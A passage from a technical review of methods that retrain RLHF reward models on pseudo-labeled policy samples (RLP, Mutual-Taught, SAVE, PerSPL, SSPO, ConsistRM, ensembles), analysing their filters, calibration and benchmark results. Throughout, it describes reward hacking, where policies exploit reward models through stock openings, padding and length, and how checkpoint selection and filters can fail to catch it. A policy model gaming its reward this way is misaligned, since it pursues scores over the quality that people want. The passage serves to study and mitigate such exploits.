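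These gains are modest relative to the sampling error, which is about 1.8 points (one standard error) for a win rate near 50% on 805 prompts. In addition, the figures for ordinary RLHF come from an earlier study. The gains of 3 and 5 points on two smaller benchmarks amount to 3 prompts out of 100 and 4 out of 80.

A variant without pseudo-labels reached 49.1%. It uses pairs of policy samples only to shape the reward model's internal representations, keeping what two outputs for the same prompt share and discarding superficial differences. So about two thirds of the 3.4-point gain did not require labeling which output was better.

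Lang and colleagues also compared ways of labeling the pairs, using the simulated annotator's preferences as the correct answers.

| Labeling method | Correct labels | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy judges two samples | 52 | 46.0 |
| Reward model scores two samples | 56 | 48.9 |
| Agreement, all prompts | 55 | 48.7 |
| Agreement of at least half | 59 | 50.2 |

Agreement alone was no more accurate than the reward model's own scores. The advantage came from discarding prompts with little agreement. But the experiment didn't test keeping only the reward model's most confident labels, so it doesn't show that agreement is a better filter than confidence.

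Labels with 59% accuracy can still help if their errors are random, because random errors weaken the training signal without reversing it. The best margin for a label that is right 59% of the time is 0.36, which still has the correct sign. Systematic errors are worse because the reward model can learn them. The preferred outputs in RLP's pairs averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449, so the reward model could also have learned to favor length. The win rates don't adjust for length.

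The filter also limits what the pairs cover. It kept a request for synonyms of "tenacious", where 70% of the outputs agreed, and dropped a question about which fruit to add to a fruit salad, where only 20% did. Open-ended requests like the second have no single right answer, so people have to rely on preferences.

#### When the samples share a flaw

Agreement among the policy's samples is useful only if they make different mistakes. *Co-RL* warns that training a policy on its own signal can make its responses more alike. The samples would then agree more often without being more accurate.

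Exploits can become very common. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a policy trained on a reward model alone began about 60% of its counseling replies with "Okay", up from almost none. In a separate creative writing experiment, almost all of the policy's stories came to contain the word "galactic". If every sample contains a trait, the reward model can't learn from pairs of samples that the trait is bad.

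RLP also uses the reward model's scores to pick the preferred output, which can reintroduce an exploit. Suppose that 60% of samples begin with "Okay", that this opening raises the score more than any other feature, and that the largest group has six outputs. Grouping by meaning ignores the opening word, so the groups themselves are unbiased. But the highest-scoring output in the group begins with "Okay" unless all six lack it, so the preferred output has the opening more than 99% of the time and the rejected one only 60% of the time. Training on these pairs makes the reward model score outputs that begin with "Okay" even higher.

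### Treating the newer output as better

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) alternates between training the policy and retraining the reward model. First, the policy trains on the reward model's preferences using DPO. Then both the old and new policies answer a fresh set of prompts, and the reward model trains on pairs in which the new policy's answer is always labeled as the preferred one. This labeling assumes that training has improved the policy, in which case its new answer to a prompt should usually be better than its old one.

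Three safeguards limit the damage when this assumption fails.

- *Checkpoint selection.* During policy training, the method saves a checkpoint every 50 steps. It keeps the one that beats the previous policy most often on 2,000 validation prompts, according to the current reward model. If even the best checkpoint wins less than 60% of the time, training stops.
- *A margin filter.* The method discards a pair if the reward model scores the new answer far below the old one. The cutoff depends on how widely the reward model's scores vary.
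- *A restart.* Each update to the reward model begins from the original one, to reduce overfitting to repeated prompts.

The filter is unusual because it keeps some labels that contradict the reward model. Suppose the cutoff is 2 and the new answer in each pair is labeled as better. The filter keeps a pair if the new answer scores 3 points higher than the old one or 1 point lower, but drops it if the new answer scores 3 points lower. At the start of training, the gradient on the margin has a magnitude of only 0.05 for the first pair and 0.73 for the second. Most of the correction therefore comes from mild disagreements, which ordinary self-training would have relabeled to match the scores.

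#### Results for the reward model and the policy

The reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.7% to 85.8% after one update and 87.0% after two.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| After one update | 98.3 | 63.9 | 85.1 | 95.8 | 85.8 |
| After two updates | 98.2 | 66.3 | 87.8 | 95.7 | 87.0 |

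The whole net gain came from the Reasoning category. Shi and colleagues suggest that the policy was already stronger at reasoning, so its outputs made better training pairs there. They did not measure label accuracy by category, but the explanation fits the early losses in the other three categories.

The table compares policies trained with Mutual-Taught to policies trained with repeated rounds of DPO under a fixed reward model. It gives win rates on two sets of prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates adjust for response length.

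| Policy | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | 23.1 | 20.6 |
| Repeated DPO, round 1 | 33.6 | 30.3 |
| Repeated DPO, round 2 | 43.4 | 33.3 |
| Repeated DPO, round 3 | 47.2 | 34.7 |
| Mutual-Taught, round 1 | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| Mutual-Taught, round 2 | 54.1 | 38.4 |

Mutual-Taught did best despite using fewer prompts to train the policy. But it was already 4.8 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2 after the first round, when both methods had used the original reward model, so retraining the reward model can explain only part of the final gap. Checkpoint selection or a different learning rate may explain the early lead.

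In a separate test that better isolates the reward model, Shi and colleagues used each version to train a different policy, Mistral-7B, which had played no part in making the pairs, with one round of DPO. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 42.0% with the original reward model to 45.5% after one update and 46.8% after two, so the improvement carried over to the new policy.

#### Which pairs helped?

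Mutual-Taught's full training set mixes the new-versus-old pairs with self-training data, meaning outputs from the first policy step labeled by the original reward model. Training the reward model on only the self-training data did not clearly reduce its benchmark accuracy, but the resulting policy's win rates fell by 6.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.5 on Arena-Hard. With only the new-versus-old pairs, the reward model was slightly less accurate, but the policy's win rates fell by less.

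Two alternative filters showed a similar pattern, doing slightly better than the chosen filter on RewardBench but worse on AlpacaEval 2. Both accept a label only when it agrees with the reward model. One keeps only the pairs in which the new answer scores much higher, and the other keeps every pair but always labels the higher-scoring answer as preferred.

This is some of the best evidence that labels which can contradict the reward model are more useful than its own predictions.

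#### What if the policy only learned to exploit the reward model?

In that case, the rule labels the exploits as improvements. The margin filter doesn't catch them, because it guards against new answers with low scores, and the reward model scores exploits too highly. In the earlier example, a padded answer scores 3.5 and a plain one scores 0.5. If the old policy wrote the plain answer and the new one padded it, the pair easily passes the filter. If a later policy dropped the padding, its better answer would score 3 points lower, and a cutoff of 2 would remove the pair.

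Checkpoint selection has the same weakness because it uses the same scores. A policy that finds a strong exploit will win more validation comparisons and look like an excellent checkpoint.

Shi and colleagues report one case in which the policy did get worse. They divided its prompts into four sets and trained for four rounds.

| Round | Wins over previous policy, by reward model | AlpacaEval 2 |
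| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63.5 | 34.7 |
| 2 | 67.3 | 41.0 |
| 3 | 65.1 | 44.9 |
| 4 | 57.7 | 40.3 |

In round 4, the reward model still preferred the new policy's answers 57.7% of the time, even though the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell by 4.6 points. Labeling the new answers as better would have trained the reward model to favor a policy that had gotten worse. The 60% cutoff prevented this, but only by 2.3 percentage points, and the reward model's preference for the new policy was already weakening in this run. If the policy had exploited the reward model more successfully, the figure would have moved up toward the cutoff.

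Always labeling the new answer as better also causes a problem when the policy really improves, because any trait that distinguishes the two policies becomes a sign of quality, whether it matters or not. A reward model could then predict some of the labels just by recognizing which policy wrote an answer. Length could be one such trait, since the average AlpacaEval 2 response got about 12% longer between Mutual-Taught's two rounds, even though the method favors short responses when choosing pairs for DPO.

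Shi and colleagues give a proof that each round improves the result or leaves it unchanged, assuming the pseudo-labels are unbiased. That assumption fails when the policy exploits the reward model. The proof also defines improvement as a rise in the average score the reward model gives to ideal responses, which can happen simply because the model adds a constant to every score.

### Scores above and below an anchor

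RLP and Mutual-Taught retrain the reward model between rounds of policy training. SAVE (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Flip Side of RLHF*) updates the reward model at every step of reinforcement learning.

SAVE adds a second output to the reward model, called a value head. It reads only the prompt and predicts the average score of the policy's responses to it. This prediction, $V$, is the anchor. A response's advantage is its score minus the anchor:

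$$a(y) = r(y) - V$$

At each step, the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. SAVE filters out responses whose advantage is close to zero and divides the rest into those above the anchor, $Y^+$, and those below it, $Y^-$. It skips the prompt if either set is empty. Otherwise it trains the reward model to minimize

$$L = -\frac{1}{|Y^+|}\sum_{y \in Y^+}\log\frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{V}+\sum_{y' \in Y^+}e^{r(y')}} \;-\; \log\frac{e^{V}}{e^{V}+\sum_{y \in Y^-}e^{r(y)}}$$

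The first term raises the scores of the responses above the anchor as a group, and the second lowers the scores of those below it. Wang and colleagues call this a contrastive loss, though it compares responses with the anchor and never directly compares a response above the anchor with one below. A separate loss moves the anchor toward the average score of all 16 responses. The policy then trains on the updated scores.

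The filter follows a curriculum, starting strict and loosening during training. It keeps a response if $\sigma(|a|)$ is at least a threshold, which begins at 0.75 in the main experiments, equivalent to an advantage of about 1.1 in either direction. The threshold falls steadily to 0.5 by the midpoint of training, and since $\sigma(|a|)$ is never below 0.5, the filter accepts every response from then on. Loosening the filter makes sense if the reward model is getting better, but if the policy is starting to exploit the reward model, filtering stops just as the labels become less reliable.

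#### Benchmark results

Wang and colleagues started from a strong existing reward model with 3 billion parameters and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks. They compared SAVE with two simpler ways of using the same kind of samples. One pairs the highest- and lowest-scored responses, much like West-of-N but without human-labeled pairs. The other replaces the learned anchor with the actual average score of the 16 responses. The columns show results with two policies.

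| Reward model | Qwen2.5-3B policy | Qwen3-4B policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before updating | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on existing preference data | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Highest-lowest pairs | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| Group average as anchor | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |
| SAVE without the curriculum | 76.5 | 76.6 |

SAVE's best gain was 1.3 points, or 0.9 points over further training on existing data. Its results were sensitive to the reinforcement learning algorithm. With the Qwen3-4B policy, two alternatives to the main algorithm averaged 76.8% and 76.5%.

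The collapse with the group average is far larger than any of the gains. It shows how quickly a reward model can deteriorate when it uses a bad rule to label its own training samples.

#### Two correct answers

Wang and colleagues explain the weak result for highest-lowest pairs with an example. A prompt asks for the topic of a passage about early color film. The responses "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography" are both correct, and they score 7.469 and 7.719. Pairing them as the lowest and highest teaches the reward model to prefer one wording to the other. SAVE counts both as good because they score above the anchor of 5.375.

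With the Bradley-Terry loss, the margin of 0.25 gives a confidence of 0.56, so a gradient step of size 1 raises the higher score and lowers the other by 0.44 each. If these were the only two responses above the anchor, SAVE's loss would instead narrow the gap, raising the lower score by 0.08 and reducing the higher one by 0.03.

But the anchor in this example may have been too low. If these two responses were the highest and lowest of the group, every other score was between 7.469 and 7.719. No response was then below the anchor, so SAVE would have skipped the prompt. The average score must have been at least 7.469, so the anchor, which is meant to predict that average, was more than 2 points too low. An accurate anchor would have fallen between the lowest and highest scores, and SAVE would then have separated equally good responses once the filter had loosened.

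This may be why the group average did so badly. Unless all the scores are equal, some responses fall above the average and others below it, so some are treated as better than others even when they don't differ in quality. The learned anchor has to generalize from other prompts, and its mistakes can leave a uniformly good group entirely on one side. If this explanation is right, SAVE benefits from an anchor that tracks the average only loosely, which is hard to reconcile with training it to match the average.

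### What the minimax argument proves

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to train on samples from a moving policy. They describe the process as a minimax problem, in which the reward model is trained to reduce its loss on the policy's samples and the policy is trained to produce samples that increase that loss. They argue that ordinary policy training already produces the hard examples that the reward model needs.

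They write the reward model's score as the true reward plus an error, $r = r^* + \epsilon$, and make three assumptions about a small policy update:

1. It increases the average squared error, $\epsilon^2$, on the policy's samples.
2. The reward model's self-supervised loss rises by at least a fixed multiple of that increase.
3. The accompanying change in KL divergence is too small to cancel the effect.

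It follows almost immediately that the update raises the self-supervised loss, even after subtracting the KL penalty. Under the first assumption, the policy is moving toward outputs that the reward model scores very inaccurately, so the argument assumes something like overoptimization instead of showing that SAVE prevents it.

The second assumption is the weakest. The self-supervised loss measures disagreement with labels that come from the reward model's own scores, so a confident error can have a low loss. Suppose only one response is above the anchor. Its part of the loss is $-\log \sigma(a)$, where $a$ is its advantage. This is 0.47 for an honest response with an advantage of 0.5 and 0.05 for an exploit with an advantage of 3. If the policy replaces the honest response with the exploit, the squared error rises but this part of the loss falls.

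Even if all three assumptions hold, the conclusion is about the loss, not the labels. The true reward $r^*$ doesn't appear in the loss, so the proof doesn't show that reducing the loss brings the scores closer to $r^*$. A reward model could label each new exploit as good with increasing confidence, and its loss would still fall.

### Does it matter that the policy keeps moving?

To test whether SAVE depends on a changing policy, Wang and colleagues froze the policy and kept updating the reward model on its samples. Freezing the policy lowered average accuracy from 76.7% to 76.4% with the smaller policy and from 77.3% to 76.5% with the larger one. Most of the drop came from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons, where accuracy with the larger policy fell from 71.4% to 68.3%. The average drop on the other five benchmarks was only 0.3 points. So a changing policy may help, but most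 of SAVE's effect on these benchmarks doesn't seem to depend on it.

The policy results support the same conclusion. The table shows win rates for the Qwen3-4B policy, with a newer version of Arena-Hard than Mutual-Taught used. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a rival method that feeds the policy's internal states to the reward model.

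| Reward model used in training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 50.0 | 31.9 |
| Fixed original | 51.7 | 30.2 |
| R2M | 52.0 | 32.6 |
| SAVE, updated at every step | 53.3 | 33.5 |
| SAVE's final version, used with a new policy | 54.2 | 33.9 |

Training against the fixed reward model lowered the Arena-Hard score, while SAVE raised it. But the best policy came from restarting policy training with SAVE's finished reward model. The policy trained alongside that reward model had spent much of its training on scores from earlier versions. RLP avoids this problem because it also restarts the policy after retraining the reward model. However, the pairs used for retraining won't include any new exploits that the second policy finds.

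Updating the reward model at every step is at least computationally feasible. It increased SAVE's training time from 26 to 29 hours and its peak memory use from 50 to 62 gigabytes. These increases were modest because the reward model could reuse responses that the policy had already generated.

Updating the reward model as the policy changes doesn't require pseudo-labels, either. Ackermann and colleagues found that retraining on their reweighted human comparisons once every several policy updates clearly outperformed standard methods in summarization and dialogue. Their method requires the probability of each old response under the original policy, and it can't add kinds of output that are missing from the old data. But it keeps the human labels, so the output labeled better in each comparison stays the same as the policy changes. None of the experiments with RLP, Mutual-Taught or SAVE included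 this method as a baseline, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from new labels and how much from fitting the reward model to the policy's current outputs.

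## How should pseudo-labeled pairs be selected?

Most of the methods above discard some of their pseudo-labels, but they use different rules to choose which ones. Any selection rule can be described by its precision, the share of accepted labels that are correct, and its coverage, the share of unlabeled pairs it accepts. A stricter rule usually raises precision and lowers coverage.

### The trade-off

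Suppose a base model labels 10,000 ordinary pairs, none of which contain exploits. The numbers are invented.

| Confidence | Pairs | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 2,500 | 1,375 (55%) |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 3,500 | 2,380 (68%) |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 2,500 | 2,125 (85%) |
| Above 0.95 | 1,500 | 1,440 (96%) |

A threshold of 0.8 accepts 4,000 of 10,000 pairs, of which 3,565 have correct labels, so precision is 89% and coverage is 40%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 increases precision to 96% but reduces coverage to 15%. This removes 375 wrong labels, but also 2,125 correct ones.

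A rule of thumb from learning theory is that $n$ labels with precision $p$ and random errors are worth about $n(2p-1)^2$ correct labels. By this rule, the lower threshold gives the equivalent of about 2,450 correct labels, accepting all 10,000 pairs gives about 2,150, and the higher threshold gives about 1,270. Systematic errors can change this ranking because extra data won't average them out.

Pairs in the middle of the confidence range matter even more if the student starts as a copy of the base model. Hard labels initially produce larger gradients when the base model is less confident in them, so pairs between 0.80 and 0.95 would supply almost nine tenths of the initial gradient from all pairs above 0.8.

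*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on real comparisons, using reward models trained on chatbot users' reactions to responses. On the normal-difficulty part of RM-Bench, the models were right 77% to 78% of the time. Accuracy rose to 87% when only pairs with a margin above 0.2 were kept, which was about half of them. The models must have been right on more than two thirds of the discarded pairs, so the filter also removed many correct labels.

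### Rules that use one model's scores

The simplest rule is a fixed confidence threshold, as in SURF and SSRM. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a two-sided version. Response A wins if its probability is at least $\tau$, B wins if A's probability is at most $1-\tau$, and the method drops all other pairs. A fixed threshold keeps more pairs as the model becomes more confident. This is useful if the confidence is justified, but multiplying every score by ten would also push most pairs over the threshold without changing any labels.

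A quantile rule accepts a fixed share of the pairs, starting with the most confident. *GRAM-R²*, for example, keeps the top two thirds in each round. Rescaling the scores doesn't change which pairs are accepted, because the order of the margins stays the same. But the rule accepts the same share even when the model has become much less accurate.

A third option is to set the cutoff in proportion to the spread of the scores, as Mutual-Taught does. This also removes the effect of rescaling. However, if the policy's outputs become more alike, the spread and the cutoff both shrink, and trivial differences can count as clear ones. Mutual-Taught found that checkpoint selection helped the policy more than filtering the pairs did.

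Some methods change the selection rule during training. SAVE, for example, loosens its rule based on the number of training steps, not on any measurement of whether the labels have improved.

Likelihood filters, an option in West-of-N, remove outputs that the policy was unlikely to produce. The reward model may be unreliable on such outputs, and the student will rarely have to score them. But a long response usually has a lower total probability than a short one, so a filter that doesn't adjust for length will favor short responses.

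The table compares the settings of methods from earlier sections.

| Method | Type of rule | Setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SURF | Fixed confidence | Above 0.99 or 0.999 |
| SSRM | Fixed confidence | At least 0.8 |
| *GRAM-R²* | Quantile | Most confident 500,000 of 750,000 |
| West-of-N | Best and worst samples, with optional confidence and likelihood filters | 64 samples, cutoffs tuned on validation data |
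| Mutual-Taught | Margin scaled to the spread of scores | Drops only clear reversals |
| SAVE | Loosening schedule | 0.75, falling to 0.5 by mid-training |
| RLP | Agreement between samples | At least half of 10 |

The numbers in the last column aren't on the same scale. For example, SURF sums rewards, which makes high confidence easy to reach, so its thresholds are less strict than they look next to SSRM's.

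### Why the same margin can mean different things

Peng and colleagues' models score responses from 1 to 4. The Bradley-Terry formula would turn a margin of 0.2 into a confidence of 0.55, yet the pairs above that margin were right 87% of the time. The formula doesn't apply to these models, which learned from ratings instead of pairs. To get usable probabilities, Peng and colleagues fitted

$$\text{confidence} = \sigma(a \times \text{margin} + b)$$

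to half of the benchmark, choosing $a$ and $b$ to match the observed accuracy. This is called Platt scaling. On the other half, confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points. An older reward model, ArmoRM, had an average error of 8.8 points.

A single formula may not work for every prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) took a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness and scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts. The relationship between a response's score and its rank among the 100 differed across prompts. The same score margin could therefore separate two similar responses to one prompt and two very different responses to another.

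It also matters which model wrote each response. *CHARM* (2025) compared a reward model's scores for 24 language models with ratings based on human votes, and found that the reward model overvalued certain models' answers. This bias should largely cancel when both responses come from the same policy, but it may not in Mutual-Taught, where every pair contains one response from a new policy and one from an old policy.

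### Calibration when the outputs change

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tracked calibration while a policy learned to solve math problems. Their judge, a 26-billion-parameter model, gives the probability that an answer is correct. They fitted its two Platt parameters on 1,024 labeled answers from four other language models and then left them unchanged.

Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers from the changing policy, the judge's average calibration error was 0.074. Its average prediction stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout. Probabilities read directly from the language model the judge was built on had an error of 0.141.

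The judge was less well calibrated on problems that the policy usually failed. Its average predicted probability of correctness on these problems was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. It still ranked answers well, scoring a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 89% of the time. So a quantile rule might have kept working after a fixed probability threshold had become too lenient.

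The calibration also transferred unevenly between subjects. Fitting on math reduced the judge's error in four other areas, but the error on code was still 0.142. Using 100 labeled code answers cut it to 0.090. The math fit made calibration worse in all four areas for probabilities read directly from the language model. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge, so an independent test would be useful.

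A change in the share of correct answers is enough to cause this kind of failure. Suppose an answer with a given score has a 0.8 probability of being correct when half of all answers are correct, which means odds of 4 to 1. If only 17% of answers are correct, the same evidence gives odds of $4 \times 0.17/0.83 = 0.82$ and a probability of 0.45.

Preference pairs in random order avoid this problem, because A is better half the time whatever the policy does, but their calibration can still fail in another way. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and a random error, both with a standard deviation of 1. A pair with a margin of 2 is then ranked correctly 84% of the time. If the policy's outputs become more alike and the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.5, a pair with the same margin is ranked correctly only 74% of the time.

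### PerSPL: calibration for each user

PerSPL, a method by Xu and colleagues, trains a reward model that scores each response separately for each user. The unlabeled data are single responses rather than pairs, so the method has to classify each score as high or low for that user.

After training on the labeled comparisons, PerSPL assigns 1 to each of the user's chosen responses and 0 to each rejected one. It then uses isotonic regression to fit a non-decreasing function $f_u$ from scores to probabilities.

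Suppose a user's rejected responses scored −0.8, −0.3 and 0.2, and the chosen ones scored 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The chosen response at 0.1 scored below the rejected one at 0.2, so the fit gives both a probability of 0.5. It gives the lower scores 0 and the higher ones 1. With a threshold of 0.8, PerSPL would label a new response that scores 0.6 as good and one that scores −0.5 as bad, and skip one that scores 0.15.

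The accepted responses enter training with the loss

$$L = -z \log \sigma(r - \delta_u) - (1-z) \log \sigma(\delta_u - r)$$

where $z$ is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, $r$ is the score, and $\delta_u$ is the lowest score at which $f_u$ reaches one half. At the end of each round, PerSPL replaces all the pseudo-labels and reinitializes the reward component.

The example also shows a weakness, because two chosen responses were enough to produce a probability of 1. In the test on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' votes, PerSPL had 25 comparisons for each user it trained on and used them for both training and calibration. A model usually separates its training examples better than new ones, so these probabilities are likely too high.

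#### What made the unlabeled responses useful

Xu and colleagues measured the effects of the unlabeled responses and the centering penalty separately in four settings. The penalty makes scores more comparable across prompts. For users in the training set, the penalty alone changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Adding unlabeled responses without the penalty lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points, while adding them with the penalty raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points. Pseudo-labels from scores that weren't comparable therefore reduced accuracy by much more than good pseudo-labels improved it.

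The threshold mattered far less. On one dataset, varying it from 0.5 to 0.9 changed accuracy by only 0.30 points. A threshold of 0.5, which accepts nearly every pair, was 0.19 points worse than the setting Xu and colleagues used.

Xu and colleagues also tested unlabeled responses from different language models than the labeled ones. Simulated users supplied the preference labels, and the researchers reversed 20% of them to leave room for improvement. Unlabeled responses from the same six models as the labeled data raised accuracy by 3.21 points. The gain fell to 2.14 points when half the unlabeled responses came from two other models, and to 0.66 when all of them did. Switching entirely to the other models therefore removed about four fifths of the gain, even though neither had been trained against the reward model.

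### SSPO: one threshold for good and bad

SSPO (Lee et al.) scores unlabeled responses based on the average log probability that the policy gives each token, then splits all of them into winners and losers at a single threshold.

SSPO derives the threshold from the labeled pairs. It smooths the scores of the winning responses into one curve and the scores of the losing responses into another. It then chooses the threshold $\delta$ that minimizes the estimated share of mistakes:

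$$R(\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2} P(r_w < \delta) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(r_l > \delta)$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of winners and losers, and the weights of one half correspond to assuming that half of the unlabeled responses are good. SSPO recalculates the threshold for each batch and keeps a running average so that the threshold doesn't fluctuate sharply.

Labeling every response produces many wrong labels when the scores of winners and losers overlap. Suppose winners score 1 on average and losers 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold is 0.5, and 31% of the labels are wrong. Keeping only responses whose more likely label has a probability of at least 0.8 would raise precision from 69% to 86%, but only 22% of responses would be labeled.

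SSPO's loss has the same form as PerSPL's, so it trains most strongly on responses near the threshold, where the labels are least reliable. If the label errors are random, they partly cancel. The SSPO paper describes a strong signal for responses far above the threshold, but its formula makes the signal weak there.

Because pseudo-labels are unreliable early in training, SSPO starts with all the weight on the labeled pairs. That weight then decays exponentially toward the labeled pairs' share of the data, which was about 3% in a test with 611 labeled pairs and 20,786 unlabeled responses. The schedule improved the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model by 0.7 points over a fixed equal weighting.

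With 611 labeled pairs, SSPO's overall results depended on the model. Its Mistral policy reached a length-adjusted win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.2% for the best alternative and 14.9% for SSRM. With Llama3-8B, SSPO reached 14.8% and SSRM 14.9%. With ten times as many labeled pairs, SSPO led on both models.

These comparisons don't show that the pseudo-labels were accurate. The unlabeled responses came from UltraChat, an existing set of chatbot conversations, and treating a response as a winner trains the policy to imitate it. Lee and colleagues show a case in which the policy learned the format of a well-organized UltraChat answer. The main comparison has no baseline trained only to imitate the same responses.

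One of their toy experiments is also hard to interpret. The task was to prefer the shortest of ten words to the longest. SSPO was 75.7% accurate with 10 labeled pairs even when half of the labels were reversed, which leaves them with no information about which word is better. It was 56.3% accurate with 100 such pairs. The 75.7% must have come from something other than the labels, perhaps the tuning of the training settings or a tendency already present in the starting model.

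### ConsistRM: agreement between rollouts and rounds

*ConsistRM* doesn't use scores at all. Its generative reward model reads two responses, writes a critique and names a winner. For each pair it does this eight times, and each attempt is called a rollout. A vote for the first response counts as −1 and a vote for the second as +1. The pseudo-label is then

$$\hat{y} = \text{sign}(s_{\text{now}} + s_{\text{memory}})$$

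where $s_{\text{now}}$ is the average of the eight votes and $s_{\text{memory}}$ is the average of the pair's earlier pseudo-labels.

Suppose five rollouts favor the first response and three favor the second, so that $s_{\text{now}}$ is −0.25. If three of the four earlier labels favored the second response, $s_{\text{memory}}$ is 0.5. The sum is 0.25, so the label still favors the second response even though most current rollouts favor the first. The method skips a pair only if the two terms cancel exactly, so it accepts nearly every pair and relies on better labels instead of a stricter filter.

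Memory makes labels slow to change. If all the earlier labels agree and all eight new votes contradict them, the sum is zero and the method skips the pair. The label can flip only in a later round, even if it was wrong from the start.

The reward model then trains by reinforcement learning, earning +1 for a verdict that matches the pseudo-label and −1 for one that doesn't. A matching verdict earns another 0.1 if its critique is among those most similar to the other critiques of the same pair. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter model.

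| Training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 70.9 |
| Human labels | 72.5 |
| Majority vote of current rollouts (TTRL) | 71.7 |
| *ConsistRM* | 73.5 |
| *ConsistRM* without memory | 70.4 |
| *ConsistRM* without current votes | 72.3 |
| *ConsistRM* without the critique bonus | 72.2 |

Without memory, the model ended up slightly worse than before training. Plain majority voting, which also has no memory, did better. One possible reason is that the bonus for similar critiques strengthens whatever the rollouts agree on, including their mistakes. In a test on a smaller model, replacing that bonus with one for confident wording lowered average accuracy on two benchmarks from 68.2% to about 65.5%.

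Pseudo-label accuracy rose from 80.3% to 91.5% over 320 training steps. Surprisingly, retraining without the mislabeled pairs only changed benchmark accuracy from 73.5% to 73.3%. By that stage, more precise selection made little difference, at least when less than a tenth of the data was mislabeled.

The method also depends on human labels more than its description as annotation-free suggests. Before training, the developers removed every pair on which all eight rollouts matched the human label. If those eight rollouts agreed on a remaining pair, the model had therefore gotten it wrong. A starting label accuracy of 80% seems high for such a set, and the paper doesn't explain it. In ordinary use, nobody would have the labels needed to remove the easy pairs.

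### Agreement between models

When several reward models (an ensemble) judge the same output, their agreement is strong evidence that they are right if they make different mistakes. Suppose five models are each wrong on 20% of pairs, independently. All five agree on 33% of the pairs, and their shared verdict is right 99.9% of the time. Now suppose half of each model's errors fall on the same 10% of pairs, and the rest are still independent. The models agree more often, on 60% of pairs, but their shared verdict is right only 83% of the time.

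The early work on ensembles in RLHF used them to score outputs during optimization rather than to filter labels. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested two cautious ways to combine the scores, either taking the lowest score in the ensemble or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. They measured the results with a gold reward model, both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels reversed. In best-of-n sampling, the cautious scores nearly eliminated overoptimization and improved performance by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, they always reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

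Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found a limit to this approach in *Helping or Herding?*. Reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data gave quite different scores once a policy had trained against one of them. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when only the final training differed. But even these ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors, and averaging their scores or taking the lowest can't correct an output that every member overrates.

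The source of an ensemble's variety therefore matters. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs and found that they disagreed when scoring the same responses. The models shared everything except their output layers, which had only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. The ensemble needs little compute to run, but any error in the shared part can affect all ten models.

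#### Disagreement as a filter

*LEASE* applies the idea directly to pseudo-labels, keeping a pair only if confidence is high and the ensemble's predictions vary little. Suppose that for one pair, five models give the preferred behavior probabilities of 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92. For another pair, four give 0.99 and the fifth gives 0.54. The average is 0.90 both times, so a confidence threshold would keep both pairs or reject both, but the standard deviation is 0.01 for the first and 0.18 for the second.

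*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that agreement between models can identify good labels. It starts with pairs whose existing labels are of uncertain quality, then keeps the labels that two reward models support and reverses those they reject. The developers compared samples of these decisions with human judgments.

| Reward model used as filter | Humans agree with kept labels | Humans agree with reversed labels |
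| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 57% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 61% |
| Two-model filter | 86% | 92% |

The two-model filter was much more precise, especially when it reversed a label. Some of the gain may come from better reward models rather than from requiring agreement. The existing labels also provided outside information that new policy samples would lack.

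*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses disagreement to lower the reward during policy training instead of removing labels. The method combines disagreement within an ensemble of value estimates and among simulated annotators, and it reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple simulated tasks. It assumes that large reward errors occur only where uncertainty is high. Filtering pseudo-labels by disagreement requires the same assumption, which fails when models share an error and therefore agree.

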